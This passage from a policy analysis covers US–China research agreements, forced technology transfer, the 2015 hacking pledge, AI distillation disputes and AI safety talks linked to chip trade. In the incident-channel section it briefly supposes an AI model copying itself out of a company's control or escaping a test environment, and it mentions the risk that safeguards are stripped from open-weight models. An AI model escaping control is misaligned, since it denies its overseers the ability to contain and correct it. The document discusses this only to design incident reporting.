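The Corson panel's report led to National Security Decision Directive 189, which Reagan signed in September 1985 and which still separates open science from controlled technology in the United States. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This excludes industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily keep secret. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work instead of adding informal limits. US export rules contain a matching exemption for research that researchers intend to publish.

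The exemption depends on what researchers do with their results, not on how useful those results are to an army. This worked reasonably well when a physics paper needed long industrial development before it could lead to a weapon or a chip factory. In AI, a team can publish a paper together with the code and the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model the same day, so the industrial stage that the directive treats as separate has almost disappeared.

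Leading companies now keep much of their best research secret, so the exemption doesn't cover it, but a university team that independently finds the same method can publish it freely. The Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule also treated published and unpublished work differently. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not to export published weights.

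The Corson panel proposed limits short of classification for a few "gray areas", and only if a technology met four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. It needed a direct military use, or a dual use that involved production know-how. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. The United States had to be the only source, or any other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls.

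Much AI research meets the first two conditions, and some of it meets the third. The last is the hardest to meet, because Chinese laboratories are themselves major sources of published AI research. Unpublished methods of training the strongest American models probably meet it, but few of those would be part of a government science exchange.

### Laws that override the agreement

Article 6 of the 1979 text makes all cooperation subject to each country's own laws, so either government can use domestic law to block cooperation without withdrawing from the agreement. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office, which manages the agreement for the United States, from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office hosted Chinese officials that May despite the ban, which is named after Representative Frank Wolf. In September the Justice Department concluded that Congress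 could not constitutionally stop the president's staff from conducting diplomacy. Congress's auditors found in October that the office had broken the law, but the office continued to chair the joint commission.

Later versions of the Wolf amendment allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. NASA used this exception in 2023 to let researchers it funds apply for rock samples that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back from the moon. In 2025, however, it barred Chinese citizens from its buildings and networks, even if they had US visas.

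Health research had been the safest area of cooperation. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, barred Chinese institutions from its restricted databases and stopped American grant holders from passing money to foreign partners. That May the United States threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas, then dropped the threat in the London deal, so the two countries were bargaining over access to American universities as well as ethane and magnets.

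China restricts the export of samples and data more than the entry of foreign researchers. Its 2019 rules on human genetic material forbid foreigners to collect samples in China themselves, and require approval or registration for joint studies. The Data Security Law of 2021 added controls on "important data", a category that officials can define broadly. In March 2024 China exempted data from academic cooperation from its export procedures, but only if they contain no personal information or important data, so the exemption helps chemists much more than researchers who study patients.

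China's cooperation was also uneven before these laws. The Congressional Research Service says that China reportedly withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus work the United States had funded in Wuhan.

### Counting joint papers

According to Simon and Wagner, the number of papers with authors in both the United States and China peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022. A second database shows a drop of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. Over the same period, American papers with co-authors in the European Union rose by 21%, those with co-authors in Japan stayed level, and those with co-authors in India nearly doubled.

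The pandemic disrupted all these partnerships, so comparing them removes part of its effect. There are now 34% fewer joint papers with China than there would be if they had followed the European trend, 20% fewer than on the Japanese trend and nearly 60% fewer than on the Indian trend. These comparisons show that something specific to China happened, but they differ too much to show how large the effect was.

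China's borders also stayed closed until January 2023, longer than most, but that alone can't explain the decline, since CSIS notes that China's joint work with the European Union kept growing. American policy is a more likely cause. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics for hiding ties to China. The NIH investigated grant holders for similar reasons. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, though, because papers take years to produce. If the peak really was in 2017, the decline began too early for the initiative to have caused it.

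China also needed foreign partners less. More than 35% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000, compared with under 18% in 2023.

The breakdown by subject is even harder to interpret. Over a decade, joint papers on advanced neural network applications fell by 54% and those on wireless technology by about as much, while papers on genetic epidemiology rose by 78%. Simon and Wagner see a deliberate retreat from sensitive subjects. But papers on water treatment and urban transport also fell by about 46% each, and neither subject is obviously sensitive. Counts can also fall because a subject becomes less popular or changes its name, especially in AI. Wired found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, had authors from both countries in 2025. That is about 3%, almost the same share as the year before.

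Studies of individual scientists are better at isolating the effects of policy. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used publications from 2010 to 2021 to follow more than 113,000 American scientists. After the NIH investigations began, those who had worked with China became less productive than those who had worked with other countries. The difference was clearer after accounting for the papers' influence. Both groups went through the pandemic, but it may explain some of the difference because only the first group depended on laboratories in China.

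*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) finds that after the China Initiative began, the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers with earlier American collaborators fell relative to that of researchers with earlier European collaborators. The effect was strongest for the most productive researchers. This finding is in tension with Simon and Wagner's argument that separation does not seem to slow China down, although China's total output can keep rising while some of its best scientists do worse than they otherwise would.

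Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, tracked scientists through the addresses on their papers and found that departures from the United States by those of Chinese descent rose by 75% after 2018. Better salaries and laboratories in China may have contributed. The pandemic is an unlikely cause, since it made moving to China harder. They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. These percentages may be too high for the whole group, because people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer.

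### Narrower or wider

Those who want less cooperation point to how China has used past projects. In 2017 American patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents linked to work under the agreement, which China had brought to market without any commercial benefit to the United States. Some American firms thought the clean energy centre had strengthened their Chinese rivals in electric vehicles. A narrow agreement is also easier to defend at home. Seligsohn told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the Biden administration seemed to have added safeguards to make the text acceptable to its successor. The Trump administration has left the agreement in force but made little visible use of it.

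The main argument for more cooperation is that China now produces almost 30% of the world's scientific papers, nearly twice the American share. A country that cuts its contacts learns about Chinese advances later, and often only from what China chooses to publish. China IPR adds that the 2024 protocol leaves out private participants, who are more exposed than officials when relations are bad. Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that universities could publicly adopt the agreement's principles for their own work with China.

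Simon and Wagner propose sorting research into three lists. Scientists could work together freely on green-list subjects, such as seismology, and with extra safeguards on amber-list subjects. They would be barred from working together on red-list subjects, such as hypersonic weapons. Simon and Wagner would divide AI among the three lists, putting AI ethics on the green, general optimisation algorithms on the amber and military targeting on the red. Clear lists would help university lawyers, who now have to treat almost everything Chinese as risky. But optimisation algorithms are part of nearly all modern computing, so the amber list could grow until it covered most of science.

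Bringing universities back into the agreement looks easier to justify than adding sensitive fields, because their scientists already work with Chinese colleagues but aren't covered by its terms on detention and data. Private money can also sustain research on some subjects without any government agreement. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on governing AI has survived bad relations for this reason, whereas climate cooperation depended on leaders' support and shrank without it.

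### What an agreement on AI research would have to define

The 2024 protocol excludes the development of AI, but AI is now an ordinary tool in the fields the protocol covers. One of the best-known AI weather models, Pangu-Weather, comes from Huawei, which is on the US Entity List. American and Chinese forecasters who compared their methods could hardly avoid discussing the model. Negotiators would therefore have to specify whether an agreement covers research that uses AI, research that improves AI, or both.

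A research agreement would also need to list what the partners may share. Naming the subject is not enough, because a project on detecting deception in AI models could involve exchanging a published test or giving foreign scientists access to an unreleased model. Negotiators could set separate terms for papers, code, training data, model weights and records of failed experiments. Even records of failed experiments can be sensitive, because knowing which methods don't work can save a rival months of computing.

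The participants would have to include companies, since neither government trains the leading models itself. Companies would want to know who owns a joint discovery and whether a foreign partner could use it in a product. If Chinese scientists ran experiments in an American data centre, the agreement would also need to limit the computing power they could use. Otherwise, a research project could become a way round the chip controls.

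Publication may be the hardest point to settle. Both governments would want the right to withhold a dangerous result, such as a reliable way to disable a model's safeguards. But the United States exempts fundamental research from export controls only when scientists are free to publish. Brief delays to protect patents or trade secrets do not affect the exemption, although a government veto could. A safety clause in a joint AI research agreement might therefore bring the whole project under export controls, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security first agreed to treat a short security review like a patent review.

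## Rules on technology transfer and commercial theft

Companies carry far more valuable know-how between the two countries than government scientists do, and most disputes are about how willingly the owner transferred it. A company may license its technology for a fee, a government may require a transfer as a condition of entering its market, or a rival may steal the technology. Licensing needs little more than contract law and export permission. Required transfer calls for a limit on what governments may demand, and a ban on theft has little effect unless somebody can identify the thief.

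Licensing is hard to tell from required transfer because a company under pressure also signs a contract. Suppose entering China is worth 5 to each of two foreign carmakers, but each transfer of technology strengthens Chinese rivals and costs each carmaker 3. If one transfers its technology and the other stays out, the first gains 2 and the second loses 3. If both transfer, each loses 1 compared with both staying out. Neither gains by refusing alone, because it would lose 3 instead of 1. Both therefore sign willingly, even though they would have welcomed a rule that stopped Beijing from asking for the technology.

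### Technology as the price of entry

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and enforces American trade agreements, investigated China's practices for seven months under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. In its March 2018 report, summarised in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *United States Trade Representative 2025 National Trade Estimate Report*, USTR found that China pressed foreign companies to transfer technology and kept them from licensing it on market terms. It also found that China directed purchases of American companies to obtain their technology and supported hacking of American firms for commercial gain. The resulting tariffs eventually covered about $370 billion of Chinese imports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

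Pressure to transfer technology worked mostly through ownership limits and permits. For years China limited foreign carmakers to owning at most half of a local joint venture. A 2017 rule required makers of electric cars to show that they had mastered the technology for the whole vehicle, which a joint venture could hardly do without its foreign partner's know-how. In *US-China Phase One Deal*, Zhou and Gao (2020) point out that Chinese law did not explicitly make technology transfer a condition of approval.

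In a September 2018 white paper, Beijing described technology transfers by foreign companies as voluntary contracts from which those companies had profited. The South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more* reported that China also challenged the use of Section 301 at meetings of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In a 2019 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, however, a fifth of companies said they had felt compelled to transfer technology, twice the share two years earlier. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as compulsion, but some may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation.

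The United States challenged only China's written rules at the WTO. Its March 2018 case targeted measures that kept foreign patent holders from enforcing their rights against a Chinese partner after a contract ended, and others that imposed worse terms on imported technology than on Chinese technology. One rule made the foreign licensor liable if its technology infringed others' rights. Another was the rule on ownership of improvements that had also complicated joint research. China dropped both in March 2019, according to Rouse's *Phase 1 of the China-US Trade Agreement*. The United States considered its concerns met and let the case lapse in June 2021, according to a USTR report reproduced in China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

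China brought its own WTO case against the American tariffs and won in September 2020. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which lacked the three members it needed to hear a case because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never took effect.

China's Foreign Investment Law, also passed in March 2019, addressed unwritten pressure to transfer technology. Article 22 forbids officials at every level to force transfers by administrative means. China had already accepted a similar obligation when it joined the WTO in 2001. *The U.S.-China "Phase One" Deal* (Bisio, Horne and colleagues, 2020), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, says that earlier Chinese laws had forbidden technology transfer conditions "to little effect".

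### The Phase One agreement

The two governments signed the Phase One trade agreement on 15 January 2020. According to USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*, the agreement's technology chapter bars China from demanding technology in return for market entry, a permit, a subsidy or a tax credit, or as part of a joint venture. China also may not press companies to use Chinese technology instead of their own, or to disclose technical secrets that a regulator does not need. The ban covers informal pressure and the actions of local officials, who had caused much of the trouble.

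A separate chapter on trade secrets counts electronic intrusion as misappropriation and makes some lawsuits easier for owners to win. If the owner shows, for example, that the accused company had access to the secret and used materially the same information, the company has to prove that it did not misappropriate the secret.

Zhou and Gao doubt that the ban on forced transfer adds anything to Article 22, and think the main advance is China's promises of transparency and fair procedure. Bisio and colleagues object that the technology chapter has no monitoring rules, deadlines or targets. Some of this was unavoidable, since pressure to transfer technology can't be given a numerical target. But the negotiators could have required China to publish every condition it attaches to a permit, so that the United States could check them.

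The enforcement procedure starts when one government files a written "appeal" with an office in the other. Officials discuss it at three successive levels, ending with the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. The process takes about 90 days, according to USTR (2020). If the talks fail, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or take a "proportionate" measure that it chooses, which in practice probably means a tariff. The other government may not retaliate if the complainant acted in good faith. If it believes the complainant acted in bad faith, it can leave the agreement.

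No independent judge takes part at any stage. Zhou and Gao expected this to favour Washington, because the United States had promised so little that nearly every dispute would be about China's conduct. The procedure protects companies that fear retaliation, since an appeal doesn't have to name them. However, Beijing can hardly investigate a local official's threat if it doesn't know which company received it.

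### What is known of compliance

Under Phase One, China promised to buy more than $535 billion of American goods and services in 2020 and 2021 but fell short by over $217 billion, according to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025). The pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

Phase One's record on technology is harder to judge. China amended its patent, copyright and criminal laws, and a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* credits the agreement with putting some Chinese policies "on a better track". Phase One also requires China to let criminal investigations in trade secret cases begin without proof of actual losses, yet in April 2025 China's highest court and its chief prosecutors issued an interpretation that sets the criminal threshold by losses or illegal gains. China IPR (2026) concludes that successive negotiations have addressed such problems, but not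 always through "durable or verifiable reforms".

There is little public evidence of unwritten pressure to transfer technology except complaints. USTR said in 2025 that American companies still reported such pressure, and *Comments to USTR* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, asserts that China continues to force transfers on foreign investors. USTR has a stake in whether the pressure continues, because it imposed the tariffs based on its earlier findings. It has not published a count of cases that would let outsiders see a trend.

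On 24 October 2025, six days before Trump and Xi met in South Korea, USTR opened an investigation into whether China had kept the Phase One agreement. Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* noted that USTR did not say whether it would use the agreement's own procedure. The timing suggests that Washington also wanted leverage at the summit. The Congressional Research Service still treated the outcome as open in May 2026.

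The original tariffs have become nearly permanent. At the signing, Trump said he would keep them until a second agreement, because without them "we don't have any cards to negotiate with". The second negotiation never began. USTR has since continued the tariffs on some $50 billion of Chinese goods at the request of American businesses, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. China therefore gains little by complying. President Reagan's 1987 tariffs on Japanese electronics gave Japan a better incentive to comply, because he lifted the part tied to dumping when the dumping eased.

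### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The clearest promise about theft is a single sentence from September 2015. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profit from such theft. Late that August, weeks before Xi's state visit, the press reported that the administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies under the order. China then sent its top security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks.

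On 25 September the presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and they set up a hotline and twice-yearly ministerial talks. The commitments were political, with no agreed penalty for breaking them. Leaders of the Group of 20 endorsed much the same norm that November.

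The pledge does not prohibit ordinary espionage. Hackers had recently stolen US government personnel files on about 22 million people, a theft American officials blamed on China, but the pledge would not have forbidden it. The United States wanted to remain free to spy. The word "knowingly" also allowed China to deny responsibility for hackers who worked for themselves.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Of these intrusions, 182 were on American networks. The number of active intrusions fell by roughly 90% in two years, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

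The pledge cannot have started that decline. The charges against the army officers fit the date better. So does the embarrassment of public exposure, since another American security firm, Mandiant, had traced many intrusions to a Chinese army unit in 2013. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which probably discouraged officers from hacking for private clients. FireEye treated all of these as contributing factors. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it may have helped sustain it, and it best explains why China made the pledge at all.

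Better concealment may also explain some of the fall. If the share of intrusions that FireEye detected halved between 2014 and 2016, a 90% fall in its count would mean an 80% fall in actual intrusions. Concealment could explain the whole fall only if that share had dropped by 90%, which seems unlikely in two years. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempts on American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the pledge, and the choice of targets looked more like commercial theft than spying.

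FreightWaves' *USTR* reported that, while defending its tariffs in November 2018, USTR said Chinese cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since that March. The Justice Department gave more specific evidence a month later, when it charged two Chinese hackers with breaking into companies in many industries and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American and British officials accused Beijing of breaking its 2015 pledge, which Beijing denied. By then the United States had already put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, so China was facing the kind of economic penalties it had made the pledge to avoid.

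The pledge would be harder to apply today, because it depends on separating commercial motives from security ones. A stolen AI chip design helps both Huawei and the Chinese army. Washington has argued for years that such chips are a matter of national security, so China could answer that stealing the design is ordinary espionage. A new pledge would work better if it named protected targets, such as chip designs and the weights of commercial AI models, instead of relying on intent, though both countries' intelligence services would probably resist this.

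### Training on another company's answers

Distillation, in which developers train one AI model on a strong model's answers, has led to a dispute that fits neither theft nor licensing. Companies routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to distill theirs to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to train on the answers of American models. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House also accused Chinese organisations of doing this on an industrial scale. The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said that it protects intellectual property.

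DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained its R1 reasoning model on OpenAI's answers, though web pages in its training data contained some. Other critics found the complaint hypocritical, since American developers had trained on books and websites without permission. Anthropic itself had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That weakens the companies' moral position but does not make using fraudulent accounts acceptable.

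A third reply is that the practice explains little of China's progress. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, or 1% of the total. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. But a small set of excellent examples can improve a finished model considerably, so volume is a poor measure of the practice's effect. Outsiders also cannot check the accusations properly, since the evidence is in the American companies' account records.

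Existing rules cover the dispute badly:

- The 2015 pledge binds governments, and the companies accused rival developers without showing that Beijing had directed them.
- Copyright offers little help, because US law requires a human author and the companies' terms generally give customers the rights to the answers.
- Trade secret law is uncertain. Any customer can read an answer, so a single one is no secret. But a US appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that mass automated copying of insurance quotes could be improper even though each quote was public.
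- Contract law fits best, but American judgments are hard to enforce in China.

Phase One does not fill the gap, because it shifts the burden of proof to the accused when the information they used is materially the same as the owner's secret, and a model trained on another model's answers may not contain anything the owner kept secret. The United States can still act alone, such as by adding a developer to the Entity List, but China would treat that as another chip control.

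Chinese law offers a possible starting point. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as amended in June 2025, forbids a company to obtain a competitor's data by fraud or by evading technical controls. Chinese developers also already ask courts to protect their models. In 2025, a Beijing court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a rival that had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's AI model for turning photos into cartoons.

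A serious weakness of a shared ban on fraudulent access is that Beijing would see it as a way to enforce China's exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so almost any use by a Chinese developer involves evasion. Beijing might accept the ban more readily if Chinese companies could buy some access openly, with limits on training. American companies would then also know who their customers were.

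### Chinese know-how and American buyers

With TikTok and batteries, Chinese companies own the technology and the United States sets conditions for its use. In 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. China had added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports in 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to transfer the software that chooses each user's videos.

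The two governments announced a framework for TikTok in September 2025. ChinaFile's contributors noted that Trump formally approved it while Beijing stayed vague, though a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China had received "the promise of things that won't happen", meaning American restraint. The deal closed in January 2026. A new company with mostly non-Chinese owners runs TikTok's American business, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The new company retrains a licensed copy of the algorithm on American users' data.

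Licensing TikTok's recommendation algorithm let both governments claim success. China could say that ByteDance still owned the technology, and the United States could say that Americans controlled the copy. But the 2024 divestiture law also forbids cooperating with ByteDance to operate a recommendation algorithm, and a licence that relies on ByteDance for updates comes close to that.

In 2023 Ford announced that it would build and own a plant in Marshall, Michigan, and pay CATL, the world's largest battery maker, for know-how and technical help under an ordinary commercial licence. Republicans in Congress investigated the deal because they feared dependence on China. Beijing reportedly planned its own review, out of concern that the deal would give away too much technology. In July 2025 China added know-how for making certain battery cathodes to its list of technologies restricted for export.

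An American tax law passed the same month encourages companies to transfer all the know-how a battery plant needs, though China's list may forbid part of that transfer. Under the law, a plant can lose federal tax credits if a licence gives a Chinese company "effective control". One sign of such control is that the licence does not give the American plant all the know-how it needs to operate without further help.

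| Technology | Owner's government | Buyer's government |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign car designs, before China's reforms | Mostly left companies to decide | China required joint ventures and local mastery of electric-car technology |
| TikTok's algorithm | China requires export permission | The US required ByteDance to give up control or leave |
| CATL's battery know-how | China restricts some cathode technology | The US ties tax credits to full know-how and American control |

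The Phase One technology chapter was written mostly to restrain China, but its rules cover both governments. Nixon Peabody's *Phase 1 of the Trade Deal* (2020) quotes the chapter's rule that "neither Party" may keep licensing requirements that "require or pressure technology transfer" to its own companies. On a literal reading of this rule, the TikTok law may be a violation. Washington can reply that it acted for security and that ByteDance was free to leave, but foreign companies in Chinese joint ventures were also free to leave. The battery tax law is a weaker case of pressure, because the credit goes to the American factory and CATL loses nothing directly if it refuses.

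### Rules that both might accept

In May 2018 the trade ministers of the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed that no country should require or pressure foreign companies to transfer technology, in a statement reprinted by METI, Japan's economy ministry. All three would now find that rule inconvenient when dealing with Chinese battery makers. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed conditions for large foreign investors in batteries and similar industries that could include joint ventures and shared know-how. A complete ban on required transfer has therefore lost some of its natural supporters, while China is acquiring more technology of its own to protect.

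A narrower rule has better prospects. Each government could publish the conditions it places on foreign technology, including those attached to tax credits, and promise not to enforce any unpublished ones. This would still allow the TikTok law, which Congress debated openly, but would forbid a local official's private demand. The Board of Investment could discuss the lists. Business chambers could combine companies' complaints before passing them on, so that Beijing would learn which city or ministry was causing trouble but not which company had complained.

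American and Chinese companies would also benefit from a promise not to reopen approved licences. Ford cannot plan a battery plant if China's commerce ministry may stop technical help halfway through, and CATL has little reason to send engineers if Congress may cut off the plant's tax credits. The two governments could agree to apply new restrictions only to new contracts, except in a stated security emergency. China used a similar exception for old contracts to keep selling reactors to Pakistan, so the agreement would need a public list of protected contracts, with an end date for each.

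## Whether to tie AI safety talks to chip trade

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2024, and chip controls came up at their first meeting. China could promise to test its models for dangerous abilities or let inspectors into its data centres, and the United States could sell or rent China more computing power. Trading one for the other would be linkage, which means making a concession on one issue depend on a concession on another.

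### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little because the delegations had come for different purposes. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, and the Chinese wanted export controls lifted, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Singer, 2026). Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

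In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political commitment with no way to check compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible anyway, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

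An American AI model helped restart the talks under President Trump. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that the company would not release it publicly. At the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

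In September Bessent told Axios that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Days later he discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade negotiations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments published almost the same text. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the wording and reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term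 "super intelligence". Xinhua's version calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", says the channel is for "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests both governments count the New York talks as the first exchange.

The accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November differ much more. Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It presented this as Xi's own view and did not mention military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, reported by AsiaOne, he described a narrower promise that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

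Bessent's first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Both are weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because an officer who approves a computer's target list in ten seconds is "involved" but hardly in control. The White House does not appear to have published the wording, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

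By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may count as the promised November exchange, since the September texts do not specify who takes part. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel.

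### What an incident channel needs

The two governments have not defined an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough for an alert or what an alert would contain. The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier task in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Such incidents are rare and easy to recognise. An AI incident could be the theft of a model's weights, an attack on a bank by a criminal's AI agents, or a model copying itself out of a company's control, which might look like an ordinary software fault for days.

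A workable threshold would therefore list specific events instead of using a word such as "serious". For example, each government could promise an alert within 24 hours if an AI system on its territory attacks infrastructure in the other country, or if somebody steals a model that has failed an agreed safety test on biological weapons. The two governments would also need to decide whether to report military accidents this way or under the separate memorandum on crisis communication that their armed forces agreed in September to conclude. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's statement on the summit as light on details. If an AI-guided drone strayed across a border, officials could lose hours deciding which channel to use.

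Each side must also know whom to call, and that person must be willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, proposes a channel for accidents involving military command systems and argues that one empowered official on each side is enough. But the channel would have to work at night and cover private companies, so each official would need deputies, technical staff, and the authority to get facts quickly from a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Seniority alone would not help much. MacCarthy and Schonander worried about a rumour that China would send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders, to the first AI talks, because he might steer the talks towards politics.

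An alert is also useful to a rival. If a Chinese company reports that its model has escaped a test environment, it reveals a weakness that American officials could cite when they next tighten the chip rules. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that an incident will spread to the other country. A warning is worth B to the sender if the incident does spread, because the other government is then less likely to mistake it for an attack. The warning costs the sender C in any case. It pays to send it when

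p ≥ C/B

If B is 20 and C is 1, the government warns once it sees a 5% chance of spread. If the recipient may use the alert to justify sanctions, C might rise to 8, and the government would then wait until the chance reaches 40%. The warning would arrive much later in the second case, even though the written threshold would be the same.

The two governments could keep C low by promising not to use alerts as grounds for export controls or prosecutions. Washington would find it hard to promise this in full, since its enforcement agencies could hardly ignore evidence of a crime. A more realistic promise would bar agencies from using the alert itself but let them act on evidence they gathered independently.

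The two sides would also have to limit what an alert contains, because a warning about a software flaw could teach the recipient how to exploit it. Singer would set similar limits on exchanges about testing. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or share specialist knowledge of biology.

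### The case for a trade

The argument for using chips as leverage appeared soon after the export controls of October 2022. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argues that China would have to worry about losing American chips if it depended on them, but once cut off it has nothing more to lose and every reason to build its own. By denying chips at once, the article argues, Washington gave up its long-term influence over Chinese AI and sped up the search for substitutes. It recommends keeping China dependent so that the United States can deny access when it needs to. It does not propose trading chips for safety promises, but that is one obvious way to use such leverage.

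Suppose Washington licensed the sale of a fixed amount of computing power to China each quarter. In return, Chinese developers would test their strongest models for dangerous abilities and let inspectors confirm where the licensed chips were. The United States would gain information it can't get by refusing to sell, and China would get a chip supply on known terms, which it lacks today.

Washington's offer to sell the H200 for a share of the revenue, without any promise from China, strengthens the case for linkage. The actual alternative to linkage in 2026 was selling for money, though opponents often compare linkage with strict denial. If American officials consider the H200 safe enough to sell for revenue, they could at least ask for a safety commitment too.

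China has also changed its technology rules before in return for American permission, as with the missile control list it promised in 2000. This is an encouraging precedent for getting China to change its written rules, but Chinese companies' export practices improved much less than the rules did.

### The case for separate talks

Singer thinks Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He argues that both countries share an interest in managing the danger of misuse, because a model built in either can cause harm anywhere. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and oppose negotiating over risks at all. They want experts to exchange methods regularly, with each government then taking whatever precautions it thinks wise. They call this "parallel", a term from Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. They don't think the talks should aim at a treaty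 "or even shared norms", at least at first.

They would apply the separation in both directions. Washington shouldn't offer chips in exchange for restraint or use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. The second rule matters because Chinese companies publish the weights of nearly all their models, so anybody can download and alter them. There is a real danger that people will remove the safeguards, but China would see pressure to stop publishing as an attempt to weaken its industry. The United States would also be asking China to give up a practice that the Trump administration encourages at home. In 2025, the administration praised the "geostrategic value" of open models.

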